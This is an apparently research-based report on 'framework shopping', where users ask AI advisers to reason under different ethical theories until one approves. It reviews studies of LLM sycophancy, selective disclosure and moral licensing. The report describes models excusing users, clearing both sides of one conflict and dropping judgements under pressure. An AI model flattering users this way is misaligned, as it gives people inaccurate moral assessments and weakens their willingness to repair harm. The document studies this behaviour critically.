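De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their method could produce "persuasive rationalizations for a predetermined verdict", and they did not release the trained models. A framework shopper wants much the same thing, and she can name a theory likely to support her verdict, so the model only has to write the argument.

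Results from a small model don't show how frontier models behave, and size mattered even within this study. When judging arguments written by people, the small model failed to settle on a winner in 33.5% of pairs, usually because its preference changed with the order of the arguments, while a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model failed in only 10.7%. The researchers trained each version only once, and no people assessed its arguments. The study does show that training can make a model more decisive under every framework without making its judgements sounder.

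### Retelling the case from another viewpoint

A user can get approval without naming any theory, just by telling her side of the story. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests that measures how far models go to protect a user's self-image. Some of its cases come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared the narrator in an average of 42% of the cases where the forum had blamed them, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. GPT-4o told one narrator, who had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch in a park without bins, that the intention to clean up was "commendable".

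The forum could be wrong, so a later version of ELEPHANT checks whether a model contradicts itself. It takes a conflict in which the forum cleared the narrator and adds the other party's account of the same events. A model counts as morally sycophantic if it tells both narrators they did nothing wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) cites Cheng and colleagues as finding this in nearly half of cases.

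Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They gave each model 1,000 pairs of accounts, both through its consumer chat service and through its API, the connection that software developers use. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 43.0% of pairs in the chat service and 82.3% through the API. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the chat service than through the API.

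These rates may overstate how often models contradict themselves. Klem and Peters allowed only two answers, that the narrator was at fault or not, so a model that blamed nobody would have to clear both narrators and would count as sycophantic. In one of their examples, a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner first. Someone could reasonably think that neither did anything wrong.

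Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did let models blame both parties or neither. They collected 2,939 posts from the same forum, written in early 2025, and had a language model rewrite them while keeping the underlying conflict. Some versions changed trivial details, such as the weather. Others changed the viewpoint, either by switching to the third person or by keeping the first person but removing the forum's usual wording. A third group added a persuasive line, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here". The table shows how often each kind of change altered the verdict.

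| Model | Same post, asked three times | Trivial edits | Changed viewpoint | Persuasive line added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

(The first column gives the share of posts on which three identical requests did not all produce the same verdict.)

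Trivial edits had about as much effect as asking the same question again, but changing the viewpoint altered almost a quarter of verdicts. The change tended to move verdicts from blaming one person to blaming both or neither, so it did not reliably help the narrator. Declaring one's innocence raised the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 points. In one case, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models had blamed nobody, but after he added that he had done nothing wrong, three models blamed him. Retelling the case therefore gives a shopper another chance at approval, but she can't count on it.

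How the user asked for advice made a larger difference. In most of the experiment, the models had to choose a verdict from a fixed list. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva instead gave them only the story, as an ordinary chatbot user might, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many replies offered support or practical advice instead of a verdict. Another model had to infer verdicts from these replies. Two people who checked a sample often disagreed about the exact category, though they agreed much more on whether the narrator was to blame. A user who just describes her problem may therefore hear much less criticism than laboratory tests suggest.

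Adding morally relevant details can also change a verdict. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one option broke a moral rule, such as the rule against killing. They then emphasised the good that breaking the rule would do, described the suffering it would relieve, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker. Most of the shifts made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models shifted less than their older ones.

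People in a small survey shifted in the same direction, and shifted most when the dilemma involved someone close to them. Whether this shift is a mistake can depend on the framework. A care ethicist should give weight to Maya's parent, but a Kantian who thinks accepting the job was a binding promise should not let the parent's needs override it. None of these experiments on retelling assigned the models a framework, so they do not show whether an adviser told to reason as a Kantian would change its verdict if Maya mentioned her parent again.

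### Pushing back after an answer

Maya could also keep the same framework and dispute the verdict. After the Kantian refusal, she might reply that the employer will fill the post within a week, while the extra money would change her parent's life. This is a utilitarian argument, though she hasn't asked for a utilitarian answer. If the model changes its verdict, she can tell people that even the Kantian adviser agreed with her.

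Huang and colleagues tested whether models give way to this kind of pressure. They took 40 answers from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, half in which the leading theory had stayed the same across the four steps of reasoning and half in which it had changed. They then challenged each answer in three ways: reframing the case around its consequences, appealing to authority, and emotional manipulation.

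The models reported changing their judgement in 88.3% of challenges when their answers had switched theories, compared with 68.3% when they had kept to one. The gap was largest for challenges that reframed the consequences, at 80% for answers that had switched and 40% for those that hadn't. Appeals to authority worked almost every time on both groups. An adviser that keeps to one theory may therefore be harder to persuade with an argument like Maya's, but the models that did so still often reported changing their judgement.

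The evidence is thin, however. The reported p-value of .015 treats all 120 challenges as independent, but they came from only 40 answers, so the difference between the groups is less certain than the p-value suggests. The count of changed judgements includes answers that the model only modified, so full reversals may have been less common. Both models are also older open-weight systems, and current frontier models may respond differently. The researchers also did not tell either model to keep to a particular framework, whereas Maya's Kantian adviser would have been told to do so.

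Results for factual questions do not settle the matter either, because a model that stands firm on facts may still be quick to excuse a user's behaviour. According to Klem and Peters, an earlier test called SycEval, which mainly measures agreement with users' factual claims, found that models abandoned their first answer for the user's 58.2% of the time. SycEval and ELEPHANT ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on SycEval and the least on ELEPHANT.

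### Developers' rules and measured behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, but only tests of the models can show how far the companies have succeeded. Training can work against a written rule. Cheng and colleagues found that the human preference data used in training rewards socially sycophantic replies, and that some forms of this behaviour were hard to reduce through instructions or further training. In 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o after complaints that it was sycophantic.

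A rule against flattery is easiest to apply when a user complains about a verdict without giving a new reason, because the model can keep its answer. The rule does not cover an accurate answer under a framework that Maya has named. A rule on contested moral questions might require the model to mention that other theories disagree, but Maya already knows this from the two refusals above.

Klem and Peters measured four kinds of social sycophancy and found that a model's combined rate can also differ between its chat service and its API. ChatGPT's rate was 81.6% in its chat service and 63.6% through its API. Claude's rates were 63.8% and 45.4%, and Gemini's were 57.4% and 47.1%, while DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its chat service than through its API. These totals include validating a user's feelings and softening criticism, which are sometimes appropriate. Companies often add instructions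 to their chat services that encourage warmth, but Klem and Peters could not establish whether these instructions caused the difference.

A review cited by Klem and Peters found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies tested models mainly through APIs. Most people use chat services, so published rates may underestimate how much sycophancy someone like Maya would encounter.

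## What an endorsement is worth after several frameworks have been tried

Maya can truthfully tell her first employer that an ethical theory permits her to withdraw. How much weight he should give this depends on how likely she was to find such a theory even if withdrawing were wrong. The model below, made for this report, illustrates this with a simple case. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured how often an ethical framework gives the right answer.

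Suppose an action is equally likely to be permissible or wrong before anyone consults a framework. Each of five frameworks permits a permissible action with probability 0.8 and a wrong action with probability 0.2, and otherwise forbids it. Their errors are independent.

### From one verdict to five

The first case is a user who chooses one framework beforehand and consults only that one. Among 1,000 such users, about 500 would be asking about permissible actions, and 400 of them would get a permission. Of the 500 asking about wrong actions, 100 would also get a permission. So 400 of the 500 permissions would be for permissible actions, and a permission raises the probability that an action is permissible from 0.50 to 0.80.

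The same result is quicker to calculate with odds. A permission is four times as likely for a permissible action as for a wrong one (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 4 gives 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.80. A refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, so it divides the odds by 4.

Suppose a shopper tries up to five frameworks and reports only that one permitted the action. She fails to get permission only if all five forbid it. The probability of five refusals is 0.2⁵, or 0.0003, for a permissible action and 0.8⁵, or 0.328, for a wrong one. She therefore gets permission with probability 0.9997 if the action is permissible and 0.672 if it is wrong. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.49, and her report raises the probability that the action is permissible to about 0.60.

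If the listener also learns that the first permission came on the third try, he must weigh two refusals against one permission. The ratio is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, and the probability falls to 0.20, so the action looks worse than it did before the shopper asked anything.

When all five verdicts are shown and k of them permit the action, the ratio is 4ᵏ × (1/4)⁵⁻ᵏ, which simplifies to 4²ᵏ⁻⁵. The exponent is the number of permissions minus the number of refusals. Two of the five frameworks permit Maya to withdraw, so the ratio is 4⁻¹ and the probability is 0.20. This is the same as for her three tries because the two frameworks she skipped give opposite verdicts, which cancel out. Three permissions out of five would have given 0.80, and five would have given 0.999.

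These figures depend on the even starting odds. People may bring an adviser mostly plans that already trouble them. If only 30% of such plans were permissible, approval from one framework chosen beforehand would raise the probability that a plan is permissible to 0.63. Approval reported after a hidden search of five frameworks would raise it to only 0.39, so the plan would still probably be impermissible.

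### Why hiding the refusals does the damage

The 0.60 figure averages over searches of very different lengths. The table shows how often a reported permission would have come on each try, and what a listener should conclude if he knew which try produced it.

| Try that produced the first permission | Share of all reported permissions | Probability that the action is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| First | 59.8% | 0.80 |
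| Second | 19.1% | 0.50 |
| Third | 9.6% | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 6.5% | 0.06 |
| Fifth | 5.0% | 0.02 |

A listener who hears only that a framework permitted the action cannot tell these cases apart. If he assumes that the shopper asked once, he will put the probability at 0.80. If he knows how shoppers behave, he will put it at 0.60, which is right on average but much too high for Maya, whose permission came from the third framework she tried. Maya saw the two refusals, so on this model she should put the probability at 0.20. She overrates her endorsement if she remembers only the last answer.

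Consulting more frameworks does no harm in itself. Maya's two refusals had left the odds at 1 to 16, and the utilitarian permission was evidence in her favour that raised them to 1 to 4. It also doesn't matter that she stopped as soon as she liked the answer, provided the listener sees every verdict. Someone who had planned to ask those three frameworks and got the same replies would have the same ratio of 1/4. Her motive affects the evidence only if it leads her to leave out the refusals.

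If a user chooses a framework before asking, the adviser's permission is honest evidence, but it is weak and can still be misleading. If Maya had committed to utilitarianism and asked nothing else, she could fairly have put the probability that her withdrawal was permissible at 0.80. Someone who looked up all five verdicts would have put it at 0.20, because they would have known more than Maya, even though she had concealed nothing.

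*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a similar problem in economics. A sender runs one experiment in public, may then run others in private, and chooses which of the extra results to show the receiver. A receiver who assumes that he has seen every result holds what the paper calls a "naive belief", which corresponds to the 0.80 above. Concealment reduces the sender's credibility only when the receiver does not know how many extra experiments she could have run. If he knows the maximum, she can run that many and disclose them all, which proves that she is hiding nothing.

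If an adviser offered exactly five frameworks, Maya could prove the same thing by showing all five verdicts. But she can ask a general chatbot for rule utilitarianism, Stoicism or a theory of her own, so she can't show that any list of verdicts is complete. The more frameworks she could have tried, the weaker the evidence from a bare permission. With ten independent frameworks available, it supports a probability of 0.53. With twenty, it supports 0.50, which is where the listener started.

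Framework shopping also hurts honest users. Suppose half of all users fix one framework beforehand, the other half shop among five, and a listener cannot tell them apart. A reported permission then supports a probability of 0.67 that the act is permissible, whereas an honest user's report would support 0.80 if the listener knew she had fixed her framework beforehand. Likewise, in the economists' model, a sender can do worse than if she could rule out private experiments.

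### Frameworks that overlap or differ in reliability

Five agreeing verdicts justify 0.999 confidence only if the frameworks err independently. Condorcet's jury theorem relies on the same assumption. It holds that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be correct as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption "notoriously violated" among real voters. Ethical frameworks also have a good deal in common. All five give suffering some moral weight, and philosophers have revised most of them to avoid the same repugnant conclusions.

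A standard formula treats k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ as equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models judging how two sentences relate, for instance whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for ten models, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

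Those studies compared different models' answers to one question, whereas a user like Maya asks one model to apply different theories. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to her situation. In that study, language models scored how acceptable the narrator's behaviour was in 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit, under utilitarianism, deontology, virtue, justice and common sense. Correlations between scores under different theories ranged from 0.55 (deontology and utilitarianism) to 0.83 (justice and virtue).

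Some of that correlation is harmless. Even the independent frameworks in the model above give verdicts that correlate at 0.36, because each tends to be right. On the model's assumptions, the correlations that Yuan and colleagues found would mean that the frameworks' errors correlate at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. But the language models they used are old, and one prompt asked for all five scores together, which may have made the scores more similar.

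An error correlation of 0.4 changes the figures considerably. A simple way to model this is to suppose that in 40% of cases all five frameworks give the same verdict, which is as reliable as one framework's, and that in the other 60% their verdicts are independent. Unanimous permission then supports a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.999. Permission from a hidden search supports 0.66 instead of 0.60, because a shopper whose first framework forbids the act is less likely to find another that permits it. Maya's mixed verdicts still give 0.20, since in this model frameworks disagree only when their verdicts are independent.

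Asking again under a different framework may sometimes not produce an independent verdict. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) describes asking GPT-4o and three other models whether to depart from a stated policy, with instructions to reason as a deontologist, a consequentialist or a virtue ethicist. The models usually stuck to the policy under every framework and justified this in the vocabulary of the one they had been given. Such an adviser would frustrate a framework shopper, but it would also mislead an honest user who took matching verdicts for separate confirmations.

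Frameworks may also deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose Maya has good arguments that utilitarianism is right 95% of the time and each of the others only 60%. A utilitarian permission then has a ratio of 19, and each of the others has a ratio of 1.5. Her two permissions and three refusals now give a probability of 0.89 that the act is permissible. Each framework's proper weight is the logarithm of its ratio. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, show that adding two members to a group improves its decisions if their combined weight exceeds that of any existing member. Here, the four weaker frameworks combined have less weight than utilitarianism. The calculation is sound only if Maya's trust in utilitarianism does not depend on what it permits, since a shopper who chooses the weights after seeing the verdicts can get almost any result.

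A framework can be lenient as well as unreliable. If it permits 95% of permissible actions and 60% of wrong ones, its permission multiplies the odds that an action is permissible by only about 1.6, while its refusal divides them by 8. Its refusals are therefore much stronger evidence than its permissions, but a shopper is most likely to report a permission.

The adviser's mistakes further lower the value of a permission. If it wrongly reports a permission in 10% of the cases where the framework forbids the action, the false-permission rate for each framework rises from 0.20 to 0.28. One permission from a framework fixed beforehand supports a probability of 0.75 that the action is not wrong. A user who tries up to five frameworks will get a permission for 81% of wrong actions, and that permission supports a probability of only 0.55. *MOREBENCH* found that models handle some theories worse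 than others, so a shopper may have the best chance of approval with the theory her adviser understands least.

### The parallel with statistical tests

Researchers face the same temptation when they can analyse their data in several ways. By convention, many accept a result as significant if its p-value is below 5%. *Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) describes a researcher who keeps trying analyses until one passes this test or she runs out of "creativity or patience". This is called p-hacking, and it is close to what Maya did.

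Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated experiments in which no real effect existed and the researcher measured several outcomes but reported only a significant one. With ten uncorrelated outcomes, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to roughly 40%, which matches the formula above for wrong actions (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). The rate rose less when the outcomes were correlated, and larger samples did not lower it. In a survey they cite, more than 60% of researchers admitted to reporting outcomes selectively, and respondents rated it the most defensible of the questionable practices.

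*Posterior-Hacking* (Simonsohn, 2014) shows that reasoning with likelihood ratios, as the model does, does not avoid the problem. In Simonsohn's simulations, a researcher willing to use four common tricks obtained a result significant at the 1% level 20.1% of the time when there was no real effect, and a likelihood ratio above 3, a common Bayesian standard, 20.8% of the time. He quotes a textbook by Andrew Gelman and colleagues, according to which the data "should include information on how the observed values arose". For Maya's employer, the data would include the two refusals.

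Language models make this sort of search easy in research too. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 tasks in which social scientists have such models label texts for later analysis. A researcher who chose among 18 models and a few rewordings of the instructions could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the untrue hypotheses, and nobody could easily tell afterwards that she had done so.

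Framework shopping is harder to correct for than multiple testing. A statistician sets the false-positive rate and can lower it to allow for the number of tests. Ten tests at 0.5% each, for example, keep the overall rate just under 5%. Nobody knows the false-permission rate of Kantian ethics, so a listener can tell that he should discount Maya's endorsement but not by exactly how much. Ten outcomes can also pose ten different questions, since a drug may improve sleep without improving mood, whereas the model assumes that all five frameworks address one question with one right answer.

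### If there is no moral truth

A moral anti-realist, who denies that there are moral facts independent of what people value, will reject that assumption. On her view, an endorsement cannot be evidence that withdrawing is "really" permissible, because there is no such fact. *Value uncertainty* raises the general question of what moral uncertainty could mean for someone who thinks "morally important" is not a coherent concept.

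The arithmetic needs a claim that can be true or false, but the claim doesn't have to be about moral facts. *Moral uncertainty and moral realism are in tension*, an essay from a series on anti-realism, proposes replacing moral uncertainty with several narrower ideas. One is uncertainty about a person's "idealized values", roughly the values she would hold if she were fully informed and had reflected well. The starting figure of 0.5 then becomes the chance that Maya would approve of withdrawing after such reflection. The 0.8 becomes the chance that a framework permits something she would approve of, and the 0.2 becomes the chance that it permits something she would reject.

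On this reading, every step of the calculation still holds. A permission from a hidden search of five frameworks supports a probability of 0.60, not 0.80, that Maya would stand by her decision, and her two refusals still lower it to 0.20. Overlapping frameworks and a careless adviser weaken the evidence as before. An anti-realist therefore has her own reason to care about the refusals, because if she ignores them she may do something she would later reject.

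But the result no longer holds for everyone. The employer learns something about Maya's values, but not whether he has a legitimate complaint. A framework's reliability also depends on who is using it. If Maya has always sided with promises when they conflicted with good results, she learns little about what she would approve of from a utilitarian permission, however many philosophers defend the theory. Even five refusals would be weak evidence for someone whose considered judgements regularly depart from all five theories.

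For some questions, there may be no fact about what Maya would conclude. The same essay allows that a person's values can be "under-defined", and she might approve of withdrawing if she considered her parent first but disapprove if she considered the promise first. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers make this plausible, though their participants reflected only briefly. In such a case, neither 0.5 nor any figure derived from it is the probability of anything.

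Someone who rejects both moral truth and idealised values can still object that what the employer hears could mislead him. If the employer hears that an ethical theory permits the withdrawal, he may well assume that ethical theories generally permit it, when three of the five forbid it.

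## What an endorsement does to the user's later conduct

An endorsement that is poor evidence can still change what Maya does. It may give her a justification for the act she asked about. Without the utilitarian permission, she might have kept the first job, or at least apologised and offered to help find a replacement. The endorsement may also make a different, later act feel permissible, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Having treated the job offer as a serious ethical question, she might feel freer to exaggerate her travel expenses at the new company.

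A designer would have different reasons to worry about the two effects. If an endorsement only justifies the act it concerns, it does harm when it is mistaken, and better advice would reduce that harm. If it also licenses later acts, correct advice could do harm too, because Maya would behave worse afterwards even if she had been right to withdraw.

### Moral credits and moral credentials

*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways in which good behaviour could license bad behaviour. One is through moral credits, which work like money in a bank. A person earns them by doing good and spends them on acts she still recognises as wrong.

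Moral credentials instead change how people interpret the later act. Xiao and colleagues cite one observation that restaurants with a dress code were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke it after turning away a White couple for the same reason. The first refusal made the second look like an even-handed use of the rule. In theory, credentials matter most when an act can be interpreted in more than one way.

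If Maya had earned credits, she would think that padding her expenses was wrong but offset by her credits. With credentials, she might not think she was padding them at all, because she would reason that someone who consults Kant about a job offer is unlikely to cheat over a taxi fare.

Research on credentials began with Monin and Miller (2001). In their first experiment, participants said whether five statements about women were right or wrong. Some read crude versions, such as the claim that most women are better off at home taking care of the children. Others read versions about "some women", which are harder to reject. Monin and Miller expected that rejecting the crude statements would make people feel they had proved they were not sexist. Everyone then imagined running a cement company that needed someone to bargain with builders, and said whether the job suited one sex better.

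Men who had read the crude statements expressed a stronger preference for a man (d = 0.87). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Among women, d was only 0.10.

In the second experiment, participants earned the credential by choosing one of five applicants for a consulting job. The strongest applicant, who had the best grades and the most prestigious degree, was a White woman, a Black man or, in the control group, a White man. The other four were always White men. Of 132 participants, 110 chose the strongest applicant. Participants then read either the cement scenario or one about a police chief recruiting for a unit where officers told racist jokes. Those whose strongest applicant had been a woman leaned further towards a man for the cement job, and those whose strongest applicant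 had been Black leaned further towards a White police officer. The effect also held when Monin and Miller included participants who had chosen someone else.

### The replication record

Later replications have mostly found much smaller effects. A replication of the first experiment at many sites found an effect of d = 0.14, with no sign that it was confined to men. Xiao and colleagues repeated the second with 932 American adults, after reviewers had approved their methods and analysis. On a scale from −3 to 3, where positive scores favour a White officer, participants averaged 1.00 with the credential and 0.96 without it (d = 0.04). The credential had the reverse effect in the cement scenario, where participants who had seen a female star favoured men less (0.73 compared with 1.10, d = −0.39). These figures exclude the few who preferred a woman or a Black officer, but including them changes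 little.

The replication tested adults online, whereas Monin and Miller had tested Princeton undergraduates on paper, and these differences could have affected the result. One reviewer doubted that choosing the best-qualified applicant reveals anything about a person's attitude to race or sex. But if that choice gives people no moral credential now, it is unclear why it would have given them one in 2001.

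Estimates of the average effect across studies have also shrunk. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) review the earlier meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. The first, by Blanken and colleagues (2015), estimated an average effect of d = 0.31, but published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. This suggests publication bias, where experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this bias with two methods. One estimates how much more likely statistically significant results are to be published, and gave an effect of 0.18. The other uses the relation between studies' precision and their results to predict what a perfectly precise study would find, and gave −0.05.

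Several high-powered experiments have also failed to find licensing. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, an earlier paper by Blanken and colleagues, tested a report that people give less to charity after writing about their good qualities, and found no such effect in any of its three samples of 105, 150 and 940 people. Other researchers could not reproduce a finding that people cheat more after buying green products. One experiment reported that people who endorsed Barack Obama went on to favour a White job applicant, but a later team found no similar effect when Democrats endorsed a female candidate over male rivals.

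Failures like these could reflect a poor choice of studies to repeat. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues reduced that risk by drawing studies at random from those suitable for online use (*Moral Licensing*, 2024, slides from a talk). They tested 25 findings with samples 2.5 times the original size. In the original studies, 73% of the findings had shown licensing. In the replications only two (8%) did, one of them marginally significant. Another 20% showed the opposite effect, moral consistency, in which people who have behaved well go on behaving well. The remaining 72% showed no reliable effect. The typical original study was so small that it had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size the replication found.

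Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online, and Rotella and colleagues argue that online experiments are likely to miss the effect. If people relax their standards once they have impressed somebody else, an anonymous survey should not show it. Rotella and colleagues combined 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants in total, and sorted the results by whether anyone could see what participants decided.

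| Who could see the decisions | Number of effects | Participants | Average effect | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others were nearby but not watching | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| An observer | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

(The effects are in Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples. Some studies gave too little information to sort.)

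The best current estimate is that moral licensing does not happen when nobody else sees the decision, but it may be moderately strong when someone is watching. The data in the bottom row are about nine times as likely if licensing occurs under observation as if it does not. But that row is based on 11 effects averaging about 50 people each, and plausible values after correction range from 0.00 to 0.79. The watched and unwatched experiments also differed in other ways, since nobody assigned observation at random across the literature. A large preregistered experiment would need to vary observation directly before anyone could rely on the difference.

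One result of the meta-analysis also counts against the credentials account. If credentials work by changing how people read an act, licensing should be stronger for ambiguous acts than for plain misdeeds, but Rotella and colleagues found no such difference.

### Whether asking for advice could be a credential

Consulting an ethical adviser could plausibly make a person feel or look moral, because it suggests that she takes the question seriously. The credential would come from having asked, so she might get it even if the adviser refuses to approve. Framework shopping could strengthen the credential, because Maya can truthfully say that she checked three ethical theories, which sounds more diligent than checking one.

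Whether asking an AI for moral advice changes a user's later conduct appears to be untested. Rotella and colleagues group the ways experimenters have tried to make people feel moral into five types: imagining a good act, writing about moral qualities, stating a good intention, recalling a good deed and performing one. None of these involves asking for advice. The nearest case may be an experiment, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, in which people gave less to charity after sending victims "thoughts and prayers", which, like asking a chatbot, expresses concern with almost no effort.

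Theories of when licensing occurs give conflicting predictions here. According to the review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), people tend towards consistency when they think abstractly about how an act relates to their values, and towards licensing when they think concretely about what they have done. A conversation about Kant is abstract, which suggests consistency. But some researchers have linked licensing to good deeds that require no sacrifice and consistency to those that do. Maya sacrifices nothing by typing a question, which suggests licensing.

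Whether anyone else is watching gives a clearer prediction. Maya asked her adviser in private, where the evidence for licensing is weakest. She might feel licensed if she told her new manager how carefully she had considered leaving the other job, and the same manager then handled her expenses. Reading a favourable verdict alone at home would matter much less.

A direct experiment would randomly assign some people to ask an AI adviser about a moral decision and others to ask it something practical, such as how to format a letter. Everyone would then get an unrelated chance to cheat, some of them in front of an observer who knew what they had asked. Also randomising whether the adviser approved the moral decision would separate the effect of approval from that of asking.

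### Approval and the act in question

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the ELEPHANT tests, studied how approval affects people's view of the act they ask about. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In the first, 804 people imagined being the narrator of a conflict in which Reddit users had blamed the narrator, then read an AI response that either took the narrator's side or told them they were wrong.

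Participants rated how right their behaviour had been on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these ratings into a score for willingness to repair the conflict. Those who had read the approving response rated themselves about 2 points more in the right and scored about 1.4 points lower on willingness to repair the conflict.

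The second experiment was closer to ordinary use. Another 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and unacceptable. Participants whose AI approved rated themselves 1.03 points (about 25%) more in the right than those whose AI disapproved, and were 0.49 points (about 10%) less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a version of the paper in *Science* under the same title, with three preregistered experiments and 2,405 participants, and again reported less willingness to take responsibility and repair conflicts.

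Neither of the two 2025 experiments included a neutral adviser, so criticism from the disapproving AI may have produced much of the difference. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that affirmed users' views with a neutral one, and its results suggest that it did. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming AI did not lead users to blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, some of whom used no AI, users of the affirming AI felt no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, but more certain than users of an AI that challenged them.

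Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval but did not include a neutral adviser. That omission matters less for framework shopping than for sycophancy in general. If Maya had not switched frameworks, she would have been left with a refusal, so the useful comparison is between approval and disapproval. However, each participant in the study saw only approval or only disapproval, while Maya had read two refusals before the approval, and they may have reduced its effect.

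Ibrahim and colleagues also found that, over the three weeks, users of the affirming AI reported stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice than users of the neutral AI did. In another experiment, with 592 participants, people who had spoken to the affirming AI were more likely than those who had spoken to the neutral one to feel that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). The effect is small, but it is relevant to a shopper who stops at her first endorsement. If Maya thinks the matter is closed, she is less likely to talk to a friend who might ask how the first employer would cope.

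The three-week study also offers some evidence about licensing. If approval made people feel generally virtuous, users of the affirming AI should have rated themselves more favourably against the average person than users of the neutral one did. There was no reliable difference (d = 0.06). The comparison was not specifically about morality, so it does not rule out a narrower change in how moral they felt.

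### Whether the argument matters

Maya's endorsement comes with a utilitarian argument. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested how much such arguments add to the effect of advice. They asked 1,269 people whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". Half the versions gave a reason. The table shows how many participants then thought it right to push him.

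| Supposed source | Reason given | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, and leaving out the argument did not reliably change the advice's influence. Participants who had followed the advice found it more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT, although the wording was the same. Krügel and his co-authors suggest that people facing a painful choice welcome any way out and then find reasons for their decision.

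The word "permitted" alone might therefore have influenced Maya as much as the utilitarian reasoning did. But participants in the experiment had no stake in the stranger's fate and didn't have to justify their choice to anyone. A person who needs a reasonable-looking justification for something she wants may have more use for an argument. The analysis also included only people who correctly identified their adviser and the advice, so it may overstate the effect on someone who skims the answer.

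These experiments measured opinions and intentions, whereas Leib and colleagues (2024) measured honesty when people could earn money by lying. Advice that encouraged lying made participants more dishonest, whether a person or an AI system had written it, but advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest. If the same holds for moral verdicts, the two refusals Maya received would restrain her less than the one endorsement would encourage her. However, one experiment on lying for money is weak evidence about a decision about a job, and the bridge experiment cannot confirm the asymmetry because it had no group without advice.

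### When the framework itself rubs off

An endorsement could also affect later, different acts without moral licensing, if the user came to believe the theory behind it. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, set up one version of GPT-4o to reason from deontological principles and another from utilitarian ones. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions, exchanging about 49 messages each, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them a third time, alone.

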